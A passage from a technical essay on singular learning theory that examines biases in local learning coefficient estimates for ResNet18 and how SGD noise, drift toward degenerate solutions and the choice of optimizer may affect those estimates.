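For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.1 would give an LLC estimate of about −214,000 if the chains ran long enough. After the actual 2,850 steps, the sampler has moved only about 1/3,500 of the way, and the estimate is about −61. With a gradient of length 0.01, the estimate after the same number of steps is about −0.6.

This bias could favour the reported result. Noisier SGD tends to stay higher above the bottom of a basin, so the sampler can descend further from its checkpoints. Estimates would then be lower for higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, even if all the basins had the same LLC.

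Low training loss limits the slope bias. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so moving downhill can reduce the estimate by at most nβ* times the checkpoint's loss, which is about 46 for a training loss of 0.01 and about 5 for 0.001. Slope bias is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between runs whose training loss did reach almost zero. It could matter more for checkpoints early in training, for the few runs whose loss stayed higher, and for the penalty experiments, because penalties that strong may have kept the original loss well above zero.

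Cai's experiments show how much the LLC estimate can depend on the reference loss, which the estimator subtracts from the average sampled loss. Cai trained five three-layer networks on MNIST and estimated each network's LLC in several ways from the same samples. The usual method subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, while an alternative subtracts the lowest loss on the part of the sampler's path that Cai kept.

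| Epoch | Training loss | Estimate with checkpoint's loss as reference | Estimate with path minimum as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 |

At epoch 1 the networks were far from a minimum, and the usual estimate was strongly negative. From epoch 40 to epoch 100 the usual estimate rose by about 121, while the estimate based on the path minimum fell by about 26, so the two estimates rank these checkpoints' complexity in opposite order. The rise in the usual estimate could come from a shrinking slope bias. By the same reasoning as for ResNet18, that bias could be as large as 696 at epoch 40 but no more than 163 at epoch 100.

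The path minimum may not be a better reference, because in a network with many weights the sampler may never come near the bottom of the basin. The resulting estimate then mostly reflects how much the loss varied along the path. Cai also introduced a third estimate, which uses the variance of the sampled loss, corrected for batch noise, and needs no reference. This estimate rose from 180 to 228 over the same period. A slope lowers the usual estimate but raises the variance, so a shrinking slope alone cannot explain both increases. Even so, Cai does not interpret the increase as a change in the true LLC, because its size depended on the localization strength and it did not remain after the loss's linear trend was removed.

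These results also weaken the argument from growing confidence. Training loss fell by a factor of four between epochs 40 and 100, but the usual LLC estimate rose, so falling curvature does not always have the larger effect on it.

Other estimators may reduce some of these errors. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) replaces the reference with the training loss of predictions averaged over the posterior. The paper reports lower bias and variance than two earlier methods, but it tested only simple statistical models, such as a mixture of two Poisson distributions. The method still needs samples from the posterior, so stopping the chains too early would affect it too.

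## Why noisier SGD might favour degenerate solutions

### One number for all three settings

A common approximation treats SGD as a particle that moves downhill while random kicks push it about. It combines the learning rate, batch size and momentum into one number, the noise scale:

ηN/(B(1 − m))

Each step of plain SGD adds a random error to the weights with variance η²σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. Over the 1/η steps needed to raise the integrated learning rate by one, the variance adds up to ησ²/B. Momentum lengthens the steps, which replaces η with η/(1 − m). The resulting variance, ησ²/(B(1 − m)), acts like a temperature. Multiplying it by N, the number of training examples, gives its ratio to the temperature of the Bayesian posterior, which is 1/N because the posterior is proportional to exp(−NL).

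| ResNet18 experiment | Noise scale |
|---|---|
| Learning rate sweep | 0.5 to 20 |
| Batch size sweep | 0.5 to 31 |
| Momentum sweep | 5 to 49 |
| Learning rate sweep, momentum 0.9 | 5 to 195 |
| Batch size sweep, momentum 0.9 | 5 to 313 |

If noise affects the LLC only through this ratio, two runs with the same noise scale and the same length of training should have the same LLC, even if their settings differ. Lau and colleagues did not test this prediction, but their runs include suitable pairs. One run used a learning rate of 0.2, batches of 512 and no momentum. Another used a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 and momentum of 0.9. After 30,000 steps of the first and 60,000 of the second, both have a noise scale of 19.5, an integrated learning rate of 6,000 and 307 epochs of training. A clear gap between their LLC estimates would mean that the settings also affect the LLC in ways the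 ratio doesn't capture.

The continuous-time approximation of SGD probably leaves something out when the steps are large. It replaces SGD's separate steps with a continuous path, which works only if the gradient changes little during one step. In a direction with curvature h, the variance of plain SGD's weights around a minimum is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times the value the approximation gives, where η is the learning rate. For a curvature of 5, the true variance is less than 3 percent larger than the approximate one at a learning rate of 0.01, but twice as large at 0.2.

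Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, found signs that noisier SGD favours degenerate solutions, using a one-weight loss with a sharp minimum and a degenerate one. SGD escaped from the sharp minimum to the degenerate one if the learning rate was above a threshold and the sharp minimum was steep enough. Batch size had only a small effect, although the noise scale implies that doubling the batch size should matter about as much as halving the learning rate. In ResNet18, however, batch size clearly affected the LLC estimate.

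### What temperature alone predicts

It is tempting to say that a hotter system prefers degenerate solutions because they have more room. The volume law does not quite support this. The Bayesian tradeoff between fit and degeneracy still applies, with a temperature T in place of 1/n. If a degenerate solution has an LLC lower by Δλ and a loss higher by ΔL, the log odds in its favour are

Δλ log(1/T) − ΔL/T

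plus a constant. If the losses are equal, raising the temperature *reduces* these odds. More noise helps the degenerate solution only if ΔL is greater than TΔλ, because noise then makes its worse fit matter less. For an LLC difference of 100 and a temperature of 1/50,000, the loss difference would have to exceed 0.002.

Training loss reached zero in most of the ResNet18 runs, so this result is a problem for the simplest explanation. The explanation could still hold if the losses differed slightly, since a difference of 0.002 would be invisible on most plots. But the calculation also assumes that SGD runs long enough to visit competing solutions in proportion to their probabilities, which is unlikely with eleven million weights. A better explanation would describe how SGD moves and account for its noise being much stronger in some places and directions than in others.

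### Gradient noise near degenerate solutions

If the weights can move in some direction without changing the network's output, no training example has any gradient in that direction, so the gradient noise there is zero. In steep regions, the gradient varies more between batches, so the noise is larger. SGD should therefore leave steep regions easily and stay longer in degenerate ones, and noisier SGD should leave the steep regions sooner. Corlouer proves part of this for models that are linear in their inputs and analytic in their weights, showing that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point, where the average gradient is zero.

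The loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows how noise can also push SGD toward more degenerate solutions. It arises when a model outputs w₁w₂²x and the correct answer is zero, apart from random errors in the labels. Every point on the line w₁ = 0 has the lowest possible loss. The LLC is 1/2 along this line, except at w₂ = 0, where it is 1/4. Gradient descent without noise stops where it meets the line. In SGD, the label errors move w₁ off the line, and the slope there pushes w₂ toward zero as w₁ returns. Corlouer observed this zigzag motion toward the most degenerate point in a similar loss with two weights.

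Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, use a general rule for this kind of drift. For small steps, SGD behaves roughly as if the loss had an extra term, which at a solution equals

(η/4B) × [average squared length of one example's gradient]

Among solutions with equal loss, SGD drifts toward those with smaller gradients on individual examples. The strength of the drift is proportional to η/B, which is the noise-scale ratio when the dataset is fixed and there is no momentum.

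For w₁²w₂⁴, with inputs and label errors of variance 1, the extra term is (η/B)w₂⁴ on the line. Suppose w₂ starts at 1, where the curvature across the line is 2, and training uses the batch size sweep's learning rate of 0.01 and integrated learning rate of 1,000. The curvature falls to about 1.7 with batches of 1,024 and to about 0.06 with batches of 16. So noise can favour a flatter solution even when the losses are equal, which temperature alone could not explain.

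The true LLC is still 1/2 in both cases, because SGD approaches w₂ = 0 without reaching it. Any positive curvature, however small, contributes the full 1/2, so the LLC can never be below half the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves an inequality between these two quantities. With the short sampling chains used for ResNet18, however, this direction's estimated contribution would be about 0.49 after training with batches of 1,024 and 0.06 after batches of 16. The drift could therefore produce the reported pattern in the estimates without changing the true LLC.

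Arditi and colleagues study a case where the drift cannot change the LLC. They train linear networks to reproduce their input, with noise added to the labels. In the simplest version, the network has two weights whose product must be 1. SGD quickly reaches the curve of solutions and then drifts along it until both weights are 1 or both are −1. If the weights start at 3 and 1/3, this drift would lower the curvature across the curve from about 18 to 4, but the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the curve. They also report another group's finding that SGD can select a sharper solution when label noise is stronger in some output directions than in others. A preference for small gradient noise is therefore different from a preference for low LLC, though the two sometimes coincide.

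Because of the drift, SGD also moves within a degenerate region. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Wang et al., 2024) proves that gradient noise moves the weights systematically along degenerate directions from a broad class of symmetries, such as rescaling two adjacent layers in opposite ways. Movement along these directions leaves the true LLC unchanged.

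Where the noise vanishes completely, SGD may get stuck before reaching the most degenerate point. Consider the loss w₁⁴w₂⁶, from a model that outputs w₁²w₂³x. On the line w₁ = 0, every example's gradient is zero in both directions, so SGD can stay at a point with an LLC of 1/4, although the LLC at the origin is 1/6. Corlouer found this behaviour in a loss that was degenerate in both directions along a line, where SGD runs stayed spread out along the line while the Bayesian posterior concentrated at the most degenerate point. In a loss with two degenerate minima separated by a barrier, no run crossed to the more degenerate one, with or without momentum.

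*Stochastic Collapse*, described by Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), is a better candidate for explaining a fall in the true LLC. They study sets of weight values that SGD cannot leave once it has entered them. For example, if a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero too, and the unit stays inactive. They show that gradient noise can attract SGD toward such sets, which correspond to smaller or lower-rank networks inside the original one. Losing units in this way can free other weights to vary without affecting the output. If noisier training made more of ResNet18's units collapse, the true LLC could fall. Counting inactive units and measuring the rank of the weight matrices would check this directly.

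All of these mechanisms depend on gradient noise, which is present only while the network makes errors on its training data. In the examples above, random labels ensure that the errors never disappear. But a ResNet18 that fits every training image almost perfectly has almost no gradient on any of them, whether or not its solution is degenerate, so most of the selection would have to happen before the training loss gets close to zero. The LLC estimates that Lau and colleagues made during training could show whether the gap between runs appears that early.

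### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker make the most direct attempt to connect SGD with the Bayesian theory. They model SGD late in training as diffusion through a porous medium, like water moving through soil. The weights with low loss are the pores, and the LLC describes their volume. A particle that diffuses freely travels a typical distance proportional to the square root of time. Dead ends and narrow channels slow it down, and in the model the distance grows as

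t^(d/2λ)

where d is the spectral dimension, their measure of how fast SGD's reach grows. They argue that d cannot exceed λ, so SGD spreads no faster than a freely diffusing particle.

They also derive how long SGD takes to pass through a region, assuming noise of equal strength in all directions. The time is proportional to the volume of low-loss weights, so SGD spends longer in degenerate regions. It is also inversely proportional to the diffusion rate, so stronger noise shortens the time spent in every region by the same factor. The result therefore doesn't explain why noisier SGD would favour degenerate solutions more strongly.

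Their main claim concerns SGD's steady state, the distribution of weights that no longer changes with further training. They find that it is proportional to exp(−ηL/D), where D is the diffusion rate. Apart from the prior, the Bayesian posterior has the same form at a different temperature, so Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe SGD's steady state as a tempered posterior. The temperature depends on how easily SGD can move through the region, through the formula

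D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

where ξ is a length scale that the researcher chooses.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit this result to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists". The derivation also assumes that D, and therefore λ, is roughly constant within the region. The result therefore describes how SGD is distributed among weights with similar degeneracy, and does not directly address the ResNet18 question of which solution SGD reaches when the solutions differ in degeneracy.

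Another difficulty is that the derivation obtains a single diffusion rate by treating the noise as equal in all directions, when it actually differs between them. The justification given is that the learning rate becomes very small or the batches very large. This weakens the noise in every direction but doesn't change its ratio between steep and flat directions. The approximation therefore discards the unevenness that makes degenerate regions hard for SGD to leave. In addition, the lowest LLC estimates in ResNet18 came from the opposite settings, large learning rates and small batches.

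A test of the theory used the two-moons dataset, in which a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. SGD trained 500 small networks from different random weights on 512 points, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01. The solutions tended to have low LLC estimates. They were then grouped into clusters, and SGLD was used to approximate each cluster's share of the Bayesian posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but after the correction for temperature the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero means identical distributions).

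The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the value of ξ that best fitted the SGD solutions. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC. More importantly for ResNet18, they used only one learning rate and one batch size, so the experiment cannot show the effect of increasing noise. Its noise scale was 0.04, less than a tenth of the lowest value in the ResNet18 sweeps.

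### Evidence from other optimizers

If the path of training determines how degenerate the solution is, changing the optimizer should change the LLC. The MNIST runs with entropy-SGD support this. Entropy-SGD is designed to minimize the free energy of the region around the weights, and the LLC estimator is based on the same quantity, so Lau and colleagues expected entropy-SGD to give lower estimates than ordinary SGD, and it did. Both optimizers gave estimates around 1,000, whereas a regular model with 1.9 million weights would have an LLC of about 930,000. The experiment confirms that an optimizer can lower the estimate by targeting free energy, but it provides little evidence about whether the noise in ordinary SGD has the same effect.

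Natural gradient descent is a more relevant comparison. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which lengthens steps in directions where the network's predictions barely change. Ordinary SGD hardly moves in these directions, so natural gradient descent should be less likely to get stuck in degenerate regions. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Natural gradient descent gave higher LLC estimates across a range of network sizes.

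Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Fisher matrix makes natural gradient descent more like SGD. In the experiments, smaller multiples gave higher LLC estimates. This is good evidence that the way an optimizer treats flat directions affects the estimate. The evidence that the true LLC changed is weaker, because natural gradient descent also gave a higher Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

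In a further experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until its LLC estimate had stabilized, then continued from the same weights with each optimizer. The estimate often rose after the switch to natural gradient descent. To check whether larger steps alone could cause this, they raised SGD's learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² at the same point, but the estimate did not rise.

This neither refutes nor confirms the ResNet18 finding, which suggests the LLC should fall at a higher learning rate. The LLC did not rise, but that doesn't show that it fell. The learning rate also increased late in training, when the network may already have settled into one region, whereas each ResNet18 run used a single learning rate throughout. The training loss dropped sharply after the increase, so the network had not been close to a minimum before it, which makes LLC estimates from before and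 after the change hard to compare.

More recent work has not settled how optimizers differ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker found that Adam gave lower LLC estimates than SGD in their MNIST experiments. They also found that the distance the weights travelled correlated strongly with the LLC estimate for SGD but not for Adam. They suggest that the correlations differ because Adam rescales each weight's steps, so it effectively moves through a space with a different geometry. This rescaling can change which solution training reaches, but not the true LLC of a given solution.

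*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the newer optimizer Muon finds a solution with a higher effective rank than Adam's at the same training loss. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads over its available directions. Lower-rank solutions are often more degenerate, so Muon's solution might also have a higher LLC, but checking this would require LLC estimates because effective rank is a different quantity.

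### Whether a low LLC means a simple function

Even if noisier SGD finds solutions with a lower LLC, those solutions need not compute simpler functions. Joar Skalse raised this objection in a 2023 essay, *My criticism of singular learning theory*, and Lau and colleagues respond to it. Because the LLC depends on the architecture, a preference for low LLC is only a preference for functions that are easy to express in that architecture. Using this preference to explain why networks learn simple functions is circular, unless there is a separate reason for easily expressed functions to be simple.

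Lau and colleagues agree that the LLC alone cannot explain this. They distinguish complexity relative to a model, which the LLC measures, from complexity that does not depend on the model, such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes a function).

Lau and colleagues' one-weight model combines the identity function with a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the output differs from the lookup table by an amount proportional to w⁸, so the squared error is proportional to w¹⁶ and the table's LLC is only 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the identity. A preference for low LLC would therefore favour the random table over the simpler identity function. SGD would also tend to linger near w = 0, because the gradient almost vanishes there.

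They consider this example contrived because its single weight only mixes two predefined functions, while the weights of a real network determine the computation itself. They think the LLC of neural networks may reflect a kind of complexity that is largely independent of the architecture, but they leave this question to future research. One could test this by training different architectures to compute the same set of functions and checking whether the LLC ranks those functions in the same order each time.
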